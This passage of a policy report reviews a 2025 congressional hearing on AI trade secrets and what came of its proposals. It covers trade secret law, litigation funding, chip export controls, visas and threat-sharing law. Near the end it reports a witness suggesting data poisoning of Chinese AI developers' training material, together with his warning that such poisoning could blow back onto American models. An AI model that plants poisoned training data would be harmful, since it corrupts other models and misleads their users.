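The law also has to settle what a company may claim as a trade secret. The hardest case is Villasenor's example, in which a departing employee has the system print out an algorithm that nobody at the company understands.

Villasenor based his argument that the company owns the algorithm on the exact wording of the federal definition. The information must not be generally known to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it, and the owner is not "another person". The model law that most states have adopted is almost identical. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which a company can do by guarding the system that contains the algorithm, much as a bank can guard a sealed box. Mohr told the subcommittee that if a court ever ruled the other way, "that would be a legislative gap".

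Winning a lawsuit over such a secret can be difficult. If the former employee copied the company's code or weights, the company can point to the copied file without understanding how it works. But if the employee wrote new code that uses the same algorithm, the company must describe the algorithm, and Villasenor thought a phrase such as "an AI-based algorithm for stock trading" would be far too vague. The complaint must contain enough detail to survive an early motion to dismiss, and the company must supply much more as the case goes on.

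The company could do what the employee did and ask the system to describe its algorithm. But an AI system's description of itself can be wrong, as when R1 identified itself as a version of ChatGPT. Villasenor's example works only if the printout is accurate, as he assumes. If it were inaccurate, the employee would have taken something less valuable and the company would have trouble proving what it had lost.

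A ruling three months after the hearing gave companies more time to work out what their secrets are. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a biotechnology case, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a company to describe its secret in detail before discovery, when each side must give the other relevant information. California's trade secret law does require the description first, partly to stop a company from looking through a competitor's files and then claiming whatever it finds there. A company that does not understand its own algorithm would be especially tempted to do that.

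Vague claims also hurt employees, who cannot avoid using a secret that nobody can describe to them. California refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, so a broad trade secret claim may be a company's best way to keep an engineer there from leaving. Such claims would limit the freedom to change jobs, which Villasenor credited with producing many new AI companies. By contrast, Issa said in his opening statement that he wanted to stop engineers with access to sensitive systems from getting around their employment agreements to work for Chinese firms.

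Companies may also use secrecy to avoid liability. Somebody injured by a self-driving car may need to question its designers and have an expert examine its source code. Villasenor thought the manufacturer should not be able to refuse by claiming trade secrecy, because a protective order would let the expert see the code without making it public. His argument relies on protective orders, which Issa had dismissed as mere promises.

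### Discovery and the people who pay for lawsuits

Mohr agreed with Issa that lawsuits can expose secrets, but he trusted judges more than Issa did. In his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, he explained that discovery in a patent case often reaches well beyond the patent. For example, a company that accuses an AI developer of copying its patented method of cooling chips might ask for the designs of the developer's whole data centre, including secret arrangements of chips that have nothing to do with the patent.

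The usual safeguard is a protective order. When Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, asked how one works, Mohr said the judge can decide who may see the information, how they must store it, and how the court will track their access. The judge can also make lawyers personally liable for leaks, which gives them a reason to be careful. A judge would write a much stricter order for a case funded by the Chinese government than for a dispute between two local dry cleaners over a formula.

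But the judge may not know who is paying for a lawsuit. In third-party litigation funding, an outsider pays, usually in return for a share of any winnings. A funder has no automatic right to see what the other side hands over, so a foreign government that wanted trade secrets would need somebody on the case to pass them on, but it might influence what the lawyers ask for and which experts they hire. Mohr wanted Congress to require disclosure of funders, especially foreign ones, so that judges could take this into account.

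Issa went further, telling the subcommittee that China was already financing lawsuits against American firms, often to extract proprietary information. Nobody at the hearing gave an example of a secret lost this way. In his statement to the House Judiciary Committee, Mohr said that foreign states have been documented funding such lawsuits, but he said only that a funder "could potentially exploit" discovery. His two sources were the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents many of the businesses that funded lawsuits target, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. People the office consulted knew of Chinese, Saudi and French involvement in funding patent cases, but could not say how much there was because so little data existed.

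The best-known example of Chinese litigation funding came to light in 2023 because a federal judge in Delaware required parties to name their funders. PurpleVine IP, a company in Shenzhen, was paying for patent lawsuits against Samsung and one of its subsidiaries. This is good evidence that Chinese firms fund American patent cases, but not that they do so to steal secrets, since they may only want a share of the damages. The lack of data is a reason for a disclosure rule, because without one nobody can find out how common the practice is.

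Congress would have to be careful about limiting discovery, because American companies need it to prove theft. Mohr noted that an American court had refused to let a Chinese defendant cite Chinese privacy law to withhold information. China has no equivalent to discovery, which makes trade secret theft much harder to prove there.

In February 2025, Issa had already introduced the Litigation Transparency Act, which would require parties in federal civil cases to disclose anyone entitled to a payment that depends on the outcome. A bill by Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican who also questioned the witnesses, would require disclosure of foreign funders and ban funding by foreign governments and their sovereign wealth funds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2025) backed federal disclosure legislation when the subcommittee held a hearing on foreign abuse of American courts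 in July 2025. Funders and some plaintiffs' lawyers objected that such rules would let wealthy defendants learn how much money the other side had to continue the case. In January 2026, the House Judiciary Committee approved a narrower bill by Issa, the Protecting Third Party Litigation Funding From Abuse Act, which still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

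## What Congress was asked to do and what became of it

### Chips

The witnesses disagreed most sharply about export controls, which restrict foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jensen told the subcommittee that the controls "have utterly been futile up to this point". Toner called them "a huge success" but, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, immediately qualified this, saying they at least showed signs of success if the government kept enforcing them.

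In his written statement to the House Judiciary Committee, Jensen argued that Chinese firms get restricted chips through intermediaries, foreign subsidiaries and the grey market. He said they also get more computing out of the chips they have, and that the state subsidises Chinese chipmakers while American companies lose sales that would have paid for research. To show the economic harm, he relied heavily on Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in question and would profit from selling more of them. He was milder in the written statement than in his testimony, calling export controls "an important tool" for slowing China and asking the government to combine them with action against theft and smuggling.

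Toner answered that a few smuggled chips matter much less than the total volume China can get. She also wanted stricter enforcement on chipmaking machines, which only a few countries produce, all of them American allies. DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 chips to train V3, and a smuggler could plausibly move that many, which weakens her argument about volume. But a developer needs many more chips for experiments before the final training run, and still more to serve customers.

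Both witnesses used DeepSeek as evidence. Jensen wrote that illicit trade and domestic investment gave China the computing power for such models. Toner said DeepSeek had imported its chips after the October 2022 controls but before the stricter ones of 2023, which suggests a flaw in how the first rules were written rather than in controls themselves. She added that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as his biggest limitation, and if he was right, calling the controls "utterly futile" was an exaggeration.

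Mohr gave the only numbers, citing a projection that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China 4.6 million. The projection comes from a December 2024 paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which is also Jensen's think tank. The lead of about three to one would be larger in computing power if the Chinese chips were slower on average. But American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls, so the ratio doesn't show how much the controls contributed.

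Issa asked whether foreign competitors need the chips if they can use American models over the internet. Mohr's statement similarly describes distillation as a way of hijacking the computing work behind an American model. Jensen agreed this was a problem but did not want to cut off people who use the models for things like breast cancer research. Toner suggested that Congress ask AI companies what they log and how they detect misuse.

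Near the end of the hearing, Issa proposed a bargain. He said American AI companies depend on chips that the government keeps from China, so a company with access to them "really must work with the government" to guard what it builds. Nobody objected, and he declared a consensus. The lack of objections is weak evidence of agreement, because Toner had already told Massie that cooperation should most likely not be compulsory. The bargain would probably also need a new law, because a company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence to which the government could attach security conditions.

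The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, offered foreign buyers something like Issa's bargain. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how many advanced chips most of them could import, and required buyers to meet security standards for the largest purchases. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Jensen thought the rule hurt American companies more than China. On 13 May 2025, six days after the hearing, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

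The government then loosened its limits on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules that allowed case-by-case licences and capped quantities. Nvidia's newest chips were still off limits then. The remaining controls had some effect, since Reuters still described chip curbs that "bite" in November 2026.

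By then Chinese models were close behind American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Jensen could take this as proof that the controls had failed, and Toner could reply that without them China might be level or ahead. The gap doesn't show which of them is right, because it also reflects distillation, engineering and the chips that Washington allowed China to buy. The comparison excludes the stronger models that American companies have not released. A country short of chips might also train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many customers.

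### Foreign researchers

Johnson, Raskin and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, argued that the administration's visa policies were driving away people who build American AI. Johnson said that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the top 43 American AI companies, and that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields came from abroad. Both figures match a 2023 study by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more open immigration. The study drew its companies from a *Forbes* list of promising private AI firms, which excludes giants such as Google, and a company counts as immigrant-founded if at least one founder was an immigrant. Toner gave the same ratio, saying that two-thirds of top AI start-ups had an immigrant founder.

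Issa asked whether Chinese students who train in AI at American universities are in effect forced to take what they have learned back home. Toner replied that more than 85% of Chinese AI researchers were still in the country after five or ten years, citing work by colleagues at CSET. Similarly, a 2022 CSET study found that about 90% of Chinese nationals who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in 2017. Most of them, however, had graduated before relations with China soured, and the study did not cover students who leave after a bachelor's or master's degree, whom Issa's question included.

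He then said that many of those who stay do so on one temporary status after another, and that people who cannot count on remaining have less reason to be loyal. He also worried that the Chinese government could force researchers to hand over secrets by threatening their relatives in China. Toner agreed that this was a real concern, but for a small fraction of them. Issa answered that "we only need one to give away the secrets."

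Excluding Chinese researchers would not necessarily make American secrets safer, although one leak can be enough. Jensen said losing visa holders would halve his own laboratory. A researcher who is refused a visa may also take his skills to a Chinese competitor, and Toner said Chinese recruitment programmes were already exploiting the uncertainty. Issa himself wanted to revive reform of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, to recruit and keep the best people from around the world. Permanent status might make researchers more loyal, but it would not protect their parents in China.

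In her April 2026 Senate testimony, Toner called for "a scalpel" and "not a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". Under her proposal, companies would identify particular people who should not see the most sensitive secrets and monitor the people who do see them. She thought state employment law might discourage such intensive vetting and wanted Congress to consider removing the obstacles. The Ding case supports her proposal for monitoring, because his uploads to a personal account were a warning sign regardless of his nationality.

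Visa policy became stricter after the hearing, though not consistently. In late May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within weeks, Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, initially for a year. The immigration service later said the fee did not apply to people changing status within the country, which exempted many graduates of American universities but not engineers hired directly from abroad.

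### The other proposals

The witnesses' remaining proposals ranged from creating a new crime to renewing a law that was about to expire.

| Proposal | Proposer | How it would work | What is known of its fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make some distillation a crime | Jensen | Punish intentional distillation that breaks a company's terms of service | Distillation was still not in itself illegal in November 2026 |
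| Treat AI companies as critical infrastructure | Jensen, Andersen | Give them more threat intelligence and help after attacks | The White House proposed a threat-sharing centre for AI in July 2025, which is a narrower step |
| Set minimum security standards | Andersen | Require them of companies in strategic technologies and of federal contractors | Congress ordered a security framework for AI bought by the Pentagon in December 2025 |
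| Screen outbound investment | Andersen | Restrict American investment in sensitive Chinese technology | Enacted in December 2025, with detailed rules due by March 2027 |
| Keep foreign investment review strong | Mohr | Make sure the review covers deals that expose trade secrets | The Treasury announced a faster track for allied investors in May 2025 |
| Help small firms with security | Mohr | Expand grants and other resources | A federal pilot had awarded $3 million in 2024, before the hearing |
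| Protect security cooperation from antitrust law | Toner | Let competitors work together against common threats | Toner was still asking for official guidance in April 2026 |
| Expand government testing with companies | Toner | Build on voluntary testing and intelligence sharing | The programmes were still small in April 2026 |
| Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Andersen | Keep legal protection for companies that share threat data | Extended temporarily, to 11 December 2026 |

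Of the proposals, outbound investment screening got furthest in Congress. Andersen told the subcommittee, "We do not vet outbound investments that may expose sensitive technology." That was not quite right, because a Treasury rule in force since January 2025 barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required them to report others. But the rule rested on an executive order that any president could revoke, and Andersen was asking Congress to put such a system into law. After years of debate, Congress did so in the annual defence authorisation act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act gave the Treasury 450 days to write the rules.

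American investment in Chinese companies is only indirectly connected with trade secrets. An American fund that invests in a Chinese company supplies money and perhaps advice, but doesn't usually hand over another American company's secrets. A Chinese investor with a seat on the board of an American start-up, however, may see that company's secrets every month. Mohr's proposal dealt with this second risk through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. The faster track for allied investors saves them time but doesn't bring more Chinese deals under review.

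The same defence act required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. Andersen had wanted minimum requirements across strategic technologies. He compared them to the body armour he wore on patrol in Iraq, which he had never regarded as burdensome regulation. Issa asked whether a marine wearing every available piece would be too slow for the mission, and Andersen agreed that requirements should fit the risk. A purchasing rule matches requirements to risk fairly well for companies that sell to the military, but it does not apply to start-ups that don't.

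Mohr was particularly concerned about small companies. He cited a review of a federal programme that funds research by small businesses, which found that the Chinese government had targeted "nearly all" of the sampled recipients. Such companies would find a strict standard hardest to meet, so Andersen's proposal would work better if Congress also adopted Mohr's. Jensen preferred tax credits to mandates, and worried that voluntary cooperation with the government would become "voluntold".

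Making distillation a crime has the opposite problem, because the law would be easy to enforce against Americans but hard to enforce against the companies in China that Jensen had in mind. It would also let AI companies decide, through their terms of service, what conduct could send a customer to prison. The Supreme Court raised a similar worry in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it rejected a reading of the federal hacking law that might have made ordinary breaches of computer-use rules crimes. Limiting the crime to intentional violations, as Jensen proposed, would help. The international agreements he proposed would also help, but only if China joined them or their members could reach Chinese firms' assets.

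Toner advised the Senate in 2026 to avoid measures aimed only at distillation, because they might restrict how American companies sell their products or take staff away from looking for Chinese cyberattacks. She preferred defences that work against several threats at once.

### Sharing information about threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats with the government or each other. For example, an AI company that notices thousands of suspicious accounts using the same few internet addresses can send those addresses to its competitors, which can then check their own traffic. Ben Cline asked about renewing the act, and Andersen said he would support renewal, partly so that company lawyers would have one less reason to "whine" to him about liability.

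The act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and Congress then revived it with short extensions. A longer renewal stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs its homeland security committee, insisted on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). DiMolfetta reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the next defence authorisation act (2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The latest extension ran only to 11 December 2026.

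Toner told the Senate that AI companies were using the act to share information about distillation, but that their lawyers advised them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust liability. At the House hearing, she had suggested a "safe harbor", a legal guarantee that cooperation on safety and security would not count as an antitrust violation. By 2026 she was asking for Justice Department guidance on how to interpret the existing law, which would be easier to get.

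The fear of liability looked more reasonable in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Toner's request was more modest than Amodei's, because competitors can exchange the addresses of suspicious accounts without holding back their products, as an agreement to slow down might require. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance (*AI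 & Antitrust*, 2026).

At the hearing, Toner told Massie that her top priority was to expand the voluntary programmes in which national security agencies share intelligence with AI companies and help test their models. If she had to choose, she thought it more important for the government to inform the companies than for the companies to inform the government. In 2026 she added that slow security clearances could keep AI company employees from seeing the intelligence meant to help them.

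Designating AI as critical infrastructure could widen this exchange. The government recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, which at the time of the hearing included information technology but not AI. Fitzgerald asked Andersen whether AI should be added. Andersen said yes, because it would bring AI companies into closer contact with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency (which shares its initials with the 2015 act), and create an opportunity to examine minimum requirements. Much of what CISA offers is advice that companies may ignore, so the designation alone would not make them secure.

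Andersen joined CISA in September 2025 as head of its cybersecurity division and became acting director in February 2026. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that the leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee supported him, after a year of deep cuts to the agency's staff and budget. But in November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, as permanent director. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, reported that CISA had by then gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director. Andersen was still acting director a week later, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump's latest CISA nominee*, reported industry doubts about whether LoSapio would keep him on. Even a permanent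 director could not have carried out Andersen's main proposal alone, because the president decides which sectors count as critical infrastructure.

### Going on the offensive

Jensen and Andersen thought defence and lawsuits would not be enough against a foreign state. Jensen wanted intelligence agencies to collect evidence of Chinese theft and declassify what they could, so that prosecutors could use it in American and allied courts. In extreme cases, he said, the president might authorise covert sabotage of the thieves' systems, though he acknowledged that this was outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction. Andersen called for an "offensive cyber posture" that would disrupt attackers before they did harm.

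The two parts of Jensen's plan conflict. Evidence used in court has to be open to challenge, and disclosing it may show China how American agencies got it. Sabotage can stay secret, but then no judge examines whether the target was guilty. That scrutiny mattered in the Ding case, where prosecutors alleged a link to the Chinese government and the judge found insufficient evidence of it.

Jensen also suggested data poisoning, but admitted a "real risk of that blowing back on us, given how these models are trained". Developers train models partly on text written by other models, so false material planted for a Chinese company might end up in an American model. He cited as a precedent the American use of software sabotage and misinformation against Soviet industrial espionage in the 1980s, but gave no evidence of how well it had worked.

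In 2026, Toner's position moved somewhat closer to Jensen's. She recommended that the FBI and intelligence agencies use their "full toolkit" to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation and whether their government was helping. She also asked the agencies to examine whether a "defend forward" approach, which means acting against threats at their source, could detect or prevent the distillation, but she did not propose sabotage.

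Issa returned to data poisoning in his written questions to Jensen after the hearing. He also asked how to counter China's recruitment programmes and its threats against researchers' families, but the printed record lists no reply from Jensen.
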